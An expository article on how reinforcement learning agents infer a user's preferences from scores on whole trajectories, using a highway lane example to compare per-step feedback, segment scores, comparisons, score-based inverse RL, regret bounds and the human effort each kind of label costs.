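# Learning what a user wants from scores on whole trajectories

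## Scoring whole runs: the setting and its terms

Learning from trajectory-level scores is a way to teach an artificial agent what a person wants. The agent attempts a task, a person watches the whole attempt and scores it with a single number, and a learning algorithm uses many such scores to estimate which behaviour the person prefers. The approach is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It suits tasks where people can tell a good attempt from a bad one but cannot write a formula for the difference.

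In *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction*, Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2024) trained an agent to drive along a simulated highway as fast as possible without hitting other vehicles. They then considered a user who also wants the car to stay in the third lane, where the speed-trained agent spent only about 11 of 50 steps. The user could correct the agent at every step, or could watch complete drives and score each one. Scoring takes far fewer judgements, but the agent then has to work out from the scores that the user cares about the lane.

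### State, action, reward and return

The simulator divides a drive into steps. At each step the agent is in a *state*, here a list of 26 numbers that covers the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the current lane. The agent then picks an *action*, which can be to change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory*, or run, is the sequence of states and actions over a whole drive. A *segment* is a continuous part of a run that is longer than one step. In this experiment a run lasts 50 steps unless a collision ends it sooner.

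A *reward function* gives each state-action pair a number for how good it is. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of the simulator's documentation, sets out the usual form for driving:

$$R = w_1\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - w_2 \cdot \text{collision}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, "collision" is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise, and the designer chooses the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards. With $w_1 = 1$ and a speed range of 20 to 30 metres per second, ten steps at a steady 27 have a reward of 0.7 each and a return of 7. The formula does not include the lane, so the return is 7 in any lane, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer the third.

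In a ten-step drive, a car spends steps 1 to 3 in the second lane, steps 4 to 8 in the third, and steps 9 and 10 in the fourth. A user who gives one point for each step in the third lane scores this drive 5. (Palattuparambil and colleagues produced their scores this way, but used a program instead of a person to count how often a run met the preference.) The learner receives the states, the actions and the score, but the score doesn't show how much each action contributed to it. Working out those contributions is the problem of *credit assignment*. Here, the lane change at step 3 deserves much of the credit because it made the next five steps in the third lane possible, and the lane change at step 8 deserves some blame for ending them.

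### Four ways to judge the same drive

| Form of feedback | What the person sees | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of each action | The drive as it happens | Up to ten signals, one per state-action pair: for instance approval of the lane change at step 3 and disapproval of the one at step 8 |
| Score for a segment | Steps 3 to 6, as a clip | One number for four steps: 3 |
| Score for the whole drive | All ten steps, usually as a replay | One number for ten steps: 5 |
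| Comparison | This drive and another with eight steps in the third lane | One choice: the other drive is better |

The best-known method for learning from judgements of single actions is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval by button or voice. The learner fits a model that predicts the trainer's signal for any state and action, then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It does not add up future signals, as ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before approving of it. On their account, this nearly eliminates the credit assignment problem, except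 for timing. When the agent takes several steps per second, a person can't label each one, so TAMER spreads each signal over the last few steps.

TAMER treats the trainer's signal as depending only on the state and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, and found that people scored the same action in the same place differently depending on what the dog had done before. Participants watched the dog complete a walk three times and judged every step on a slider from −50 to 50. Some saw it do the first two walks badly, some passably and some well, but on the third walk every dog took the same passable route. The first step of that third walk scored an average of +9.8 among people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen a passable one and −10.8 among those who had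 seen a good one.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore read the signal as an *advantage*, which is the expected return after an action minus the expected return from following the agent's current policy in that state. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), raises or lowers the probability of an action in proportion to the signal. Under this reading, the car can earn approval early in training for moving from the first lane to the second, as a step towards the third. Once it habitually drives in the third lane, driving in the second earns disapproval. Under TAMER, the later signals would contradict the earlier ones.

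Comparisons avoid numbers altogether. In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person saw two clips of one to two seconds and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The learner fitted a reward function $\hat r$ to these choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

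$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}$$

If $\hat r$ is 1 for each step in the third lane and 0 elsewhere, the model predicts that a user will prefer a drive with eight such steps to a drive with five about 95% of the time. To fit $\hat r$, the learner adjusts it until the model's predictions agree with the recorded choices. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the current $\hat r$, and the user receives new clips of that policy.

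People took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. With 700 comparisons, agents trained by this method did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The method also worked on a driving task that had no reward function. After roughly 1,300 comparisons, an agent playing the video game Enduro learned to keep its car level with other cars for much of the run, though changes of scenery disrupted this.

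Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people were much more consistent at comparing clips than at scoring them. They also tested the equivalent of a segment score, using a program that supplied the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, the learner did much worse with these totals than with comparisons, probably because the size of rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to fit. On Atari games, where the experimenters had clipped the rewards, neither totals nor comparisons were consistently better. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result.

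In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had teachers watch replays and score each full run from 0 to 10. They argue that a comparison relates a run only to the one it is paired with, that having to choose between two runs can be a burden, and that a fragment of a run is more ambiguous to judge than the whole. Scores place all runs on one scale, but the teacher has to apply that scale consistently, which Christiano and colleagues found people do poorly.

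### What the user intends, and why it is hard to write down

"Intended behaviour" can mean the whole task. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, with no other definition of a backflip. It can also mean a personal preference on top of a task the agent has already learned, like the third lane. In that case, the policy for the original task is the *task policy*, and the policy inferred from the user's scores is the *intent policy*. A further procedure has to combine the two. Palattuparambil and colleagues use policy fusion, which merges the two policies' action probabilities.

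Confusing the two meanings can lead to unsafe driving. When Palattuparambil and colleagues let an agent follow only the lane scores, which did not account for crashes, it spent about 32 of 50 steps in the third lane but crashed in roughly 30% of drives, compared with 7% for the speed-trained agent. A user who instead scores general satisfaction combines lane, speed and safety into one number, which makes it harder for the learner to separate their effects.

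The lane could instead be added to the reward function, but the size of the bonus is hard to choose. The standard highway task, on a four-lane road, already rewards driving on the right, as Farama Foundation's *Highway* explains. Suppose the car earns an extra $c$ for each step in the third lane, with the speed term as above. A vehicle ahead is doing 25 metres per second, and the next lane is clear at 30. Staying earns $0.5 + c$ per step and overtaking earns 1, so the car stays only if $c$ is more than 0.5. Behind a truck at 21, it stays only if $c$ is more than 0.9. A user who would put up with the first vehicle but not the truck needs a bonus between those two values. That user may know at once which drives they liked but have no idea what value of $c$ to set.

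Specialists struggle with this as well. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from published research on self-driving. They could calculate the relevant returns for nine, and seven of these gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon landing so that the reward matched an expert's preferences. Five saw only the returns their weights gave to example runs, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a measure of how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups were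 small, but even the participants who saw this measure adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

Judging a finished reward function by reading it is also hard. In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 55% of participants who saw only the reward functions did no better than chance at picking the better ones.

### From demonstrations to scores

When no reward function is available, the older approach is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an expert demonstrates the task and the learner infers which reward the expert was pursuing. This approach requires someone who can perform the task well. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin proposed in 2013 to learn from scored runs instead, and El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) developed the idea in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Any policy, good or bad, can generate the runs, and an expert scores them afterwards,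 so existing logs can be used.

The method describes each state by a list of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It treats the expert's score as the return of the run plus some error, and finds the weights by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data. With one feature per lane and all steps counting equally, the ten-step drive becomes one equation:

$$3\theta_2 + 5\theta_3 + 2\theta_4 = 5$$

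where $\theta_2$, $\theta_3$ and $\theta_4$ are the unknown rewards for a step in each lane. Other drives give other equations, and with enough of them the weights follow. El Asri and colleagues warn against the shortcut of treating the score as a reward for the last state. Two drives can both end in the third lane, one after eight steps there and one after two, and the same final state would then have to be worth both scores.

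They tested the method on a telephone-style system for booking appointments. Users had rated 1,734 spoken dialogues from 1 to 10, and a statistical model of those ratings then scored simulated dialogues, so users' opinions influenced the learning only indirectly. With 1,500 scored dialogues, the learned policy reached an average predicted rating of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy. It did so by shortening the average dialogue from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but task completion fell from 0.88 to 0.79.

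In the same year, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, explicitly changed the expert's role from demonstrator to judge, like a food critic who need not cook. A unique solution for $k$ features, they showed, needs at least $k$ runs whose feature totals are linearly independent, so the four-lane example needs at least four such drives. They also used a program as the scorer. In a navigation task on a satellite image, 30 random runs with scores rounded to five levels produced policies worth more than 0.8 of the optimum on average.

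Both methods assume that a person's score behaves like a sum of hidden per-step rewards. Knox and colleagues are sceptical, since they consider it difficult for people to score runs in a way that fits utility theory, though sometimes easy to say which of two runs is better.

### Fewer judgements, less detail

In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe the choice among kinds of human guidance as a trade-off between the information the agent gets and the effort the person makes. In the highway experiment, Palattuparambil and colleagues used 2,000 scored runs of up to 50 steps each, so judging every action could have taken 100,000 labels. They call step-by-step feedback "cognitively taxing" but do not measure the effort it takes.

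The loss of detail is easier to calculate. Even if the learner were told that the 5 counts steps in the preferred lane, any of 252 combinations of five steps out of ten could have produced that score. Only more drives, with different lane patterns and different scores, can narrow these down. Scoring whole runs therefore saves the person work only if the effort saved on each run is greater than the effort of scoring the extra runs the learner needs.

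## How much one label tells the learner

The learner can determine the exact value of each kind of step only if the scored runs differ enough from one another, no matter how many scores it has. If they do, a handful of scores can be enough.

### Three drives, three unknowns

Suppose a road has three lanes and a user cares only about which lane the car is in. The user watches three ten-step drives and scores them:

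| Drive | Steps in left lane | Steps in middle lane | Steps in right lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Let $\theta_L$, $\theta_M$ and $\theta_R$ be the value of one step in each lane. If each score is the sum of these values over the drive, then

$$6\theta_L + 4\theta_M = -6, \qquad 2\theta_L + 3\theta_M + 5\theta_R = 8, \qquad 8\theta_M + 2\theta_R = 4$$

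Drive 1 gives $\theta_L = -1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\theta_M$, and drive 3 gives $\theta_R = 2 - 4\theta_M$. Substituting both into the equation for drive 2 gives $\theta_M = 0$. A step is therefore worth −1 in the left lane, 0 in the middle and 2 in the right. The learner can work out these values even though the user scored only whole drives.

Now suppose the agent speeds up exactly when it is in the right lane. The three drives then contain 0, 5 and 2 fast steps, matching the right-lane column. If speed has its own value $\theta_F$, the equations fix only the sum $\theta_R + \theta_F = 2$. The user may like the right lane and not care about speed (2 and 0), care only about speed (0 and 2), or love the lane and dislike the speed (5 and −3). All three explanations fit every score, and more drives by the same agent would not show which is correct.

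The explanations give different scores to drives that the agent has not made. Ten fast steps in the middle lane would score 0, 20 or −30, depending on the explanation. The user's score for one unusual drive would show which explanation is right, since four slow steps in the right lane and six slow ones in the middle would score 8, 0 or 20.

### Learning from noisy scores

Real scores contain errors, so the equations rarely agree exactly. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, use a form of least squares. Let $D$ be a table with one row per run and one column per state-action pair, where each entry counts how often the run visited that pair, and let $V$ be the list of scores. The estimate of the step rewards is

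$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top V$$

The small positive number $\lambda$ discourages large values and guarantees that the formula has an answer even when two columns are identical. In the example with speed, a tiny $\lambda$ would give about 1 each to the right lane and driving fast, an even split that nothing in the scores supports.

Efroni and colleagues let the learner choose a new policy before each run and measure its *regret*, the total return it loses over all runs compared with always acting optimally. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the expected number of visits to the pair times the pair's reward. This makes the task a *linear bandit*, a repeated choice among options whose payoff is an unknown linear function of their known features.

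The optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to each policy's estimated return, and the bonus is large when earlier runs provide little evidence about what the policy would do. A policy of driving slowly in the right lane would get a large bonus, which makes the algorithm more likely to try it. A second method, Thompson sampling, draws a random reward function that is plausible given the scores and plans as if it were the true one.

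For $S$ states, $A$ actions, runs of $H$ steps and $K$ runs in total, they proved these upper bounds on regret, apart from constants and logarithms:

| Method | Does the learner know how actions change the state? | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Yes | $SAH\sqrt{K}$ |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$ |
| Thompson sampling, with optimism about the state changes | No | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ |

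The optimistic method has the best bound, but its choice of policy is too hard to compute. Every bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of scored runs, so quadrupling $K$ halves the bound on average loss per run. The bounds also grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a simulator that describes each state with 26 continuous numbers, unless the learner replaces the states with a short list of features.

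Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, let the user give even less feedback, only one label of good or bad per run. They assume that the probability of "good" is $\mu(w \cdot \phi)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features of the whole run, $w$ holds their unknown weights, and $\mu(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The features need not be sums over steps, so the method does not require a hidden reward for each step.

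The learner's goal also changes to maximising the chance of a "good" verdict, and the best policy for that may depend on what happened earlier in the run. Suppose the last step offers a choice between a certain gain of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of +4 and −4. If the run's total so far is 2, taking the certain gain gives a 95% chance of approval and gambling gives 56%. If the total is −4, the chances are 5% and 25%. An agent that maximised the expected sum would take the certain gain in both cases.

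Chatterji and colleagues proved that regret again grows with the square root of the number of runs. Their bound also contains $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is large if the sigmoid is nearly flat for some runs. In the worst case, $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the size of the weights.

### What bits leave out

Information theory limits how much a label can tell the learner. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A comparison with two possible answers supplies at most 1 bit, and a rating with $n$ classes supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 2.3 bits for five classes and 3.5 bits for a whole-number scale from 0 to 10. Ten yes-or-no judgements of single steps can supply up to 10 bits.

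A label gives the learner as much information as it can only if every answer is equally likely and the person makes no mistakes. Suppose a drive has ten steps, each equally likely to be inside or outside the preferred lane, and the score is the number of steps inside. Scores near 5 are much more common than 0 or 10, so a score supplies 2.7 bits on average, instead of the 3.5 it would supply if all eleven possible scores were equally likely. A user who approves 99 drives out of 100 supplies only 0.08 bits per verdict.

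The number of bits also doesn't measure what the information is about. A thousand ratings from 0 to 10 can contain almost 3,500 bits, but if the car was fast in all those drives exactly when it was in the right lane, the ratings can't show whether the user cares about speed. Some of the extra bits from a finer scale can also be noise, such as when a user's mood shifts their ratings by two points from one day to the next.

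*Fisher information* is a better guide. It measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible labels change when the unknown value changes a little. If each run supplies information $I$ about a value, the standard error of an estimate from $N$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{NI}$ at best.

### Why one thumbs-up can be nearly worthless

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study how much a learner gains when a person labels parts of a run separately. They divide each run of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, so the person labels the whole run when $m = 1$ and every step when $m = H$. They compare two kinds of label. A binary label is thumbs up with probability $\mu(x)$, where $x$ is the sum of the rewards in the segment. A sum label is $x$ plus noise.

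Consider a run of eight steps, each worth $\theta = 1$, where the learner has to estimate $\theta$. A binary label for a segment of $\ell$ steps has Fisher information $\ell^2\mu'(\ell\theta)$, where $\mu'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. Adding up the segments gives:

| Binary labels per run | Steps per label | Information per run | Runs for a standard error of 0.1 | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
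| 1 | 8 | 0.02 | 4,661 | 4,661 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 177 | 354 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.68 | 60 | 240 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.57 | 64 | 512 |

With one label for the whole run, the total is 8 and the chance of thumbs up is 99.97%. If each step were worth 0.9 instead of 1, the chance would be 99.93%, and the learner would need thousands of labels to detect the difference. For a segment of two steps, the same change moves the chance from 88% to 86%. Labelling every step separately is slightly less informative than labelling two-step segments, because a change in $\theta$ moves the total of one step by only half as much.

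Du and colleagues proved that this saturation affects learning in general. If no step's reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, their upper bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

and they proved a lower bound with nearly the same factor, so no algorithm can avoid it once the number of runs is large enough. The number of segments sits inside the exponent, which is why a few more labels per run can help enormously.

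The simulations used runs of 100 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.5$. For these values, the factor is about 3.5 with 20 segments and about 70 billion with one. Across 30,000 runs, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. A factor in the billions means that the learner makes hardly any progress within a feasible number of runs. The simulated regret itself cannot grow that much, because an agent can lose only a limited amount in each run.

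For sum labels, the upper bound is about $SA\sqrt{HK}$, and the lower bound is $\sqrt{SAHK}$. Apart from logarithms and a term that does not grow with $K$, neither depends on the number of segments $m$. More segments give the learner more numbers, but each number covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel when the learner estimates the total of a run. With whole-run scores, the upper bound improves on the optimistic method of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. The improvement comes from an initial round of runs, which the algorithm chooses to test even the least-tested combination of rewards well. This requires a mix of policies whose runs make it possible to distinguish all the rewards, and runs from an agent that always speeds up in the right lane do not.

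*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) extends these results to large state spaces, where $d$ known features of a state and action determine the reward and the next state. When the learner knows how states change, the best regret for sum labels is about $d\sqrt{HK}$ for any number of segments, with a matching lower bound. For binary labels, the exponential factor remains.

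They also let the learner cut each run into unequal parts, but their upper bound is lower when the parts are equal. The bound adds up the inverse slopes $1/\mu'$ of the segments. For the eight-step run, two segments of four steps give a sum of 113, while segments of seven steps and one step give 1,104. This comparison is between upper bounds, and it assumes that people label every segment equally well, but a car passenger may find it easier to judge one complete overtaking manoeuvre than two arbitrary halves of it.

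The finding that $m$ hardly matters for sums applies to the hardest problems in each class, and finer labels do help on some other problems. Suppose each of the eight steps has its own unknown value, the agent chooses at random whether to add or subtract it, and each step contributes independent noise with variance 1. The noise in a whole-run score then has variance 8, so the score gives information of 1/8 about each value, while eight separate scores give information of 1 about each. If every step instead adds the same unknown value, a whole-run score and eight separate scores both give information of 8 about it.

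### Do people make the errors that the theory assumes?

Du and colleagues assume that every step adds its own independent error to a sum label, so a score for four steps has four times the error variance of a score for one. Other assumptions lead to different advice. The table gives the Fisher information per run about a single shared value in the eight-step example:

| Error in each score | 1 score | 2 scores | 4 scores | 8 scores |
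|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent error at every step | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Same size for any length (variance 1) | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Size proportional to length (standard deviation $\ell$) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If people make an error of the same size on every score, whole-run scores are the most informative. If their errors grow in proportion to the length of the clip, it's better to score every step.

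Rounding is one reason to expect errors to grow with length. On a scale from 0 to 10, one point covers five steps of a 50-step drive, so rounding alone adds an error of about 1.4 steps. If the user instead scores five ten-step clips on the same scale, one point covers one step, and the combined rounding error is about 0.6 steps.

Scores can also share errors. Efroni and colleagues suggest that users who have to answer more questions may lose patience and become more negative. Similarly, the people who judged the virtual dog scored the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Collecting more scores from the same session will not average out a shift that affects them all, but comparing scores within the session cancels it.

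How much a binary label tells the learner depends heavily on the user's threshold for approval. Du and colleagues set it at zero, so the user approves any run with a clearly positive total. A user who has watched fifty good drives may well demand more. If the threshold rose to 8 and the learner knew this, one label for the eight-step run would have information of $64 \times 0.25 = 16$, almost ten times what four labels gave before. The saturation therefore comes as much from a fixed and lenient threshold as from the length of the run.

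The choice of pairs similarly affects how much a comparison tells the learner. Under the usual model, a pair of drives whose totals differ by eight steps' worth has information of only 0.02, because the answer is almost certain, while a pair whose totals differ by two steps' worth has 0.42.

Du and colleagues generated their labels from the same model they analysed, so their experiments do not test whether that model describes people. The exponential penalty is still a good reason not to ask for a thumbs-up on long runs that nearly all deserve one. The result for sums is a weaker guide to human scores, because it depends on how people's errors grow with the length of the run.

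### Learning from a fixed set of scored runs

Many learners have to work *offline*, from a fixed set of runs. Researchers long expected whole-run labels to be very inefficient in this setting, because the labels give information only about the totals of the recorded runs, and a new policy will combine steps in ways that none of those runs did.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this fear is exaggerated. Their method fits a reward function to the scores by least squares, uses it to fill in a reward for every step, and passes the result to any offline algorithm that needs step rewards. If the true reward function is among the $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated return of any policy $\pi$ is at most of the order

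$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of scored runs. The cost in runs is polynomial in the length $H$, so it grows like a fixed power of $H$ and does not double with every extra step.

$C_{sa}$ describes *coverage*, how well the data include what the new policy will do. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, of the probability that the new policy visits the pair to the probability that the policy behind the data did. Suppose the data come from an agent that chose evenly between two actions at each of ten steps, and the new policy always picks the first. At each step, the new policy is twice as likely to take the first action, so $C_{sa} = 2$. The ratio for the complete run is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and for a run of 50 steps it is about $10^{15}$. Many earlier analyses of learning from comparisons depended on the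 ratio for complete runs.

A reward function can fit every total and still be wrong about the steps, if it overrates early steps and underrates later ones. To see why this does little harm, imagine that every drive passes through the same junction. Cars arrive by road A or B and leave by road C or D, and the choice of exit does not depend on how the car arrived. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the errors that the fitted reward makes along each road. The data contain all four combinations, and the fitted totals are correct, so

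$$a + c = a + d = b + c = b + d = 0$$

Therefore $a = b$ and $c = d = -a$. The errors may be large, but they cancel on every drive through the junction, so they can't affect the planner's choice.

In the proof, any state that appears often in the data acts as such a junction. A new policy with good coverage moves mostly through these states, so the error in its total return stays small. In the speed example, the agent never drove fast in the middle lane, so the coverage ratio for that behaviour is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

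Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better in practice, the reason is probably the algorithms, not the labels. Their theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because a polynomial factor can still be large. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that with step rewards between 0 and 1 and constant coverage, a learner needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs with one score each to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. For data that include every step's reward, they cite a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. They attribute the extra factor of $H$ to combining $H$ rewards into one number.

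Their hard case is a chain of $H$ steps with one state at each step and two actions to choose from. Let the better action at each step be worth $\delta$ more, so that a learner who cannot tell the actions apart loses about $H\delta$. The number of runs it needs depends on the noise:

- If the learner sees every step's reward, it needs about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs.
- If independent step errors add up in one score, it needs about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.
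- If the score need only be right on average and can swing across its whole range from 0 to $H$, as Ren and Xie allow, it needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

When step errors are independent and every step has its own unknown value, learning from one score per run requires $H$ times as many runs as learning from step rewards. For 50-step drives, a task that needs 2,000 runs with a label on every step would need about 100,000 runs with one score each. Both methods use about 100,000 labels, so whole-run scoring would save no labels, and someone would have to watch 50 times as many drives. When a preference has only a few unknowns, such as one value per lane, whole-run scores can reduce the number of labels by nearly a factor of $H$.

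The same methods work with comparisons. Ren and Xie found the same dependence on $H$ as for scores, with extra constant factors that depend on how people compare trajectories. These factors can be large. For example, the bound for comparisons by Jia and colleagues contains $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible return, and for $V = 8$ this is almost 9 million. They trace this factor to the standard model of comparisons, in which the answer becomes nearly certain when two returns are far apart.

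### When the gap becomes exponential

Several recent results show that whole-run labels are exponentially worse than step labels in some problems. They seem to contradict the polynomial result, but each drops an assumption it depends on.

One such assumption is that the score is a sum. Ren and Xie studied a user who approves a run only if every step succeeds. Suppose each of the $H$ steps has one right action out of two, and the recorded agent chose at random. Only one run in $2^H$ earns approval, and all the others receive zero, however many mistakes they contain. The coverage ratio is only 2. For runs of 20 steps, they proved that a learner can need at least 262,144 runs to come within 1/8 of the best success rate. With a label on every step, a few dozen runs would reveal the right actions. The learner faces this problem if the user gives zero to any drive with a fault, but not if the user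 takes off a point per fault.

Another assumption is good coverage, which means that some single distribution of states and actions covers everything the candidate policies might do. Under this assumption, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for learners that choose their own runs. The algorithm needs a number of runs polynomial in $H$, which is only about $H$ times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

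Without that condition, they found an exponential gap in runs of only two steps. The agent first picks a direction $a$ from a large set of directions in $d$-dimensional space, and one hidden direction $v$ is the best. The two rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\max(a \cdot v - b,\, 0) + a \cdot v + 1\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - a \cdot v\right]$$

where $b$ is a threshold that only the direction $v$ exceeds. Each reward on its own shows how close $a$ is to $v$, and with both of them a learner needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs. In the sum, the terms with $a \cdot v$ cancel. With $b = 2/3$, every wrong direction has an expected score of exactly 2/3, and only the right one has 7/9. The learner has to try the directions one by one, and in 100 dimensions there is room for more than 600 million of them. Here the reward has a simple form, but no single distribution covers all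 the directions well. The construction is artificial, though its lesson applies to real scores: if a later step reliably offsets an earlier one, the total hides both.

Chen and colleagues also found that a learner can get stuck on the worse action if it fits a reward function first and then explores as if that function were correct. In their example, the true reward is 0.20 for the first step, followed by 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. An incorrect reward function gives 0 for the first step, followed by 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2. Both functions give a total of 0.39 for runs that end with action 2. A learner that adopts the incorrect function keeps choosing action 2, so it never sees that runs ending with action 1 total 0.40 rather than 0.38. Their algorithm avoids this problem by choosing the reward function and the estimated future returns together, favouring combinations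 that predict a high return.

All these learners also see the states and actions in each run, so they can use visit counts to treat the score as an equation about particular steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues on learners that see only the total score. In the worst case, the regret of these learners grows exponentially with $H$.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), the learner has to produce a verifier, a program that checks chains of reasoning, rather than act well itself. For chains of $n$ steps, the thesis puts the advantage of step labels over answer labels at a factor of about $n/\ln n$, or 6.7 for 20 steps, provided that different reasoning can lead to the same answers. Guo points out that this is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial gaps. However, the argument for the exact factor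 is weak. The thesis's upper bound on the error with step labels is nearly the same size as its lower bound on the error with answer labels, so the factor does not follow from them.

The last assumption is that each step counts towards the score directly. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers processes in which only the final state matters, like a product that passes or fails inspection after many stages. Each stage blurs the differences that earlier stages made, and at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference survives it. A mistake many stages before the end then leaves almost no trace in the result. With $n$ results and an initial difference of size $\Delta^2$, the learner can evaluate stages at most about

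$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end. For a million results and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, this *critical horizon* is about 110 steps if $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 if $\eta = 0.7$. Emadi notes that such processes fall outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with length.

A lane preference does not fade in this way, because a step in the third lane adds its point to the score whatever happens later. A user who cares only about whether the car arrives comes much closer to Emadi's model. Even then, steps the learner cannot evaluate have little influence on the result. At the critical horizon for a million results, replacing a bad version of a step with a good one raises the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points.

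## What each kind of label costs the person

Palattuparambil and colleagues consider step-by-step feedback both taxing and "non-intuitive". Their scores came from a program, so they could not test either claim. They also expect that a person scoring whole runs would tire, score more arbitrarily, let one run influence the score of the next and label fewer runs than the program did. In an initial test, their method did worse with fewer scored runs to learn from.

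### How researchers measure effort

*Cognitive load* is the mental effort a task demands. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after the task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. The original version weights these six ratings by their importance to the task. The raw version, which *DexDirect* (2026) uses in a study of robot teaching, averages them without weights.

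*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who taught a robot by answering questions about their preferences with 12 from an earlier study who had moved the robot's arm by hand. On average, they rated physical demand at 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm, with no evidence that the questions took more mental work. The physical difference would change the raw average of all six ratings by less than 5 points, so that average can hide it.

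Questionnaires also depend on how people remember the task. A more direct test is to give them a second task while they label, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour. If they react slowly, the labelling is probably taking up most of their attention. Time per label is easy to record, although a quick label may be a careless one. Researchers can check consistency by showing a person the same run twice and comparing the scores. Signs of fatigue include answers that become slower or less consistent over the session, and people giving up early.

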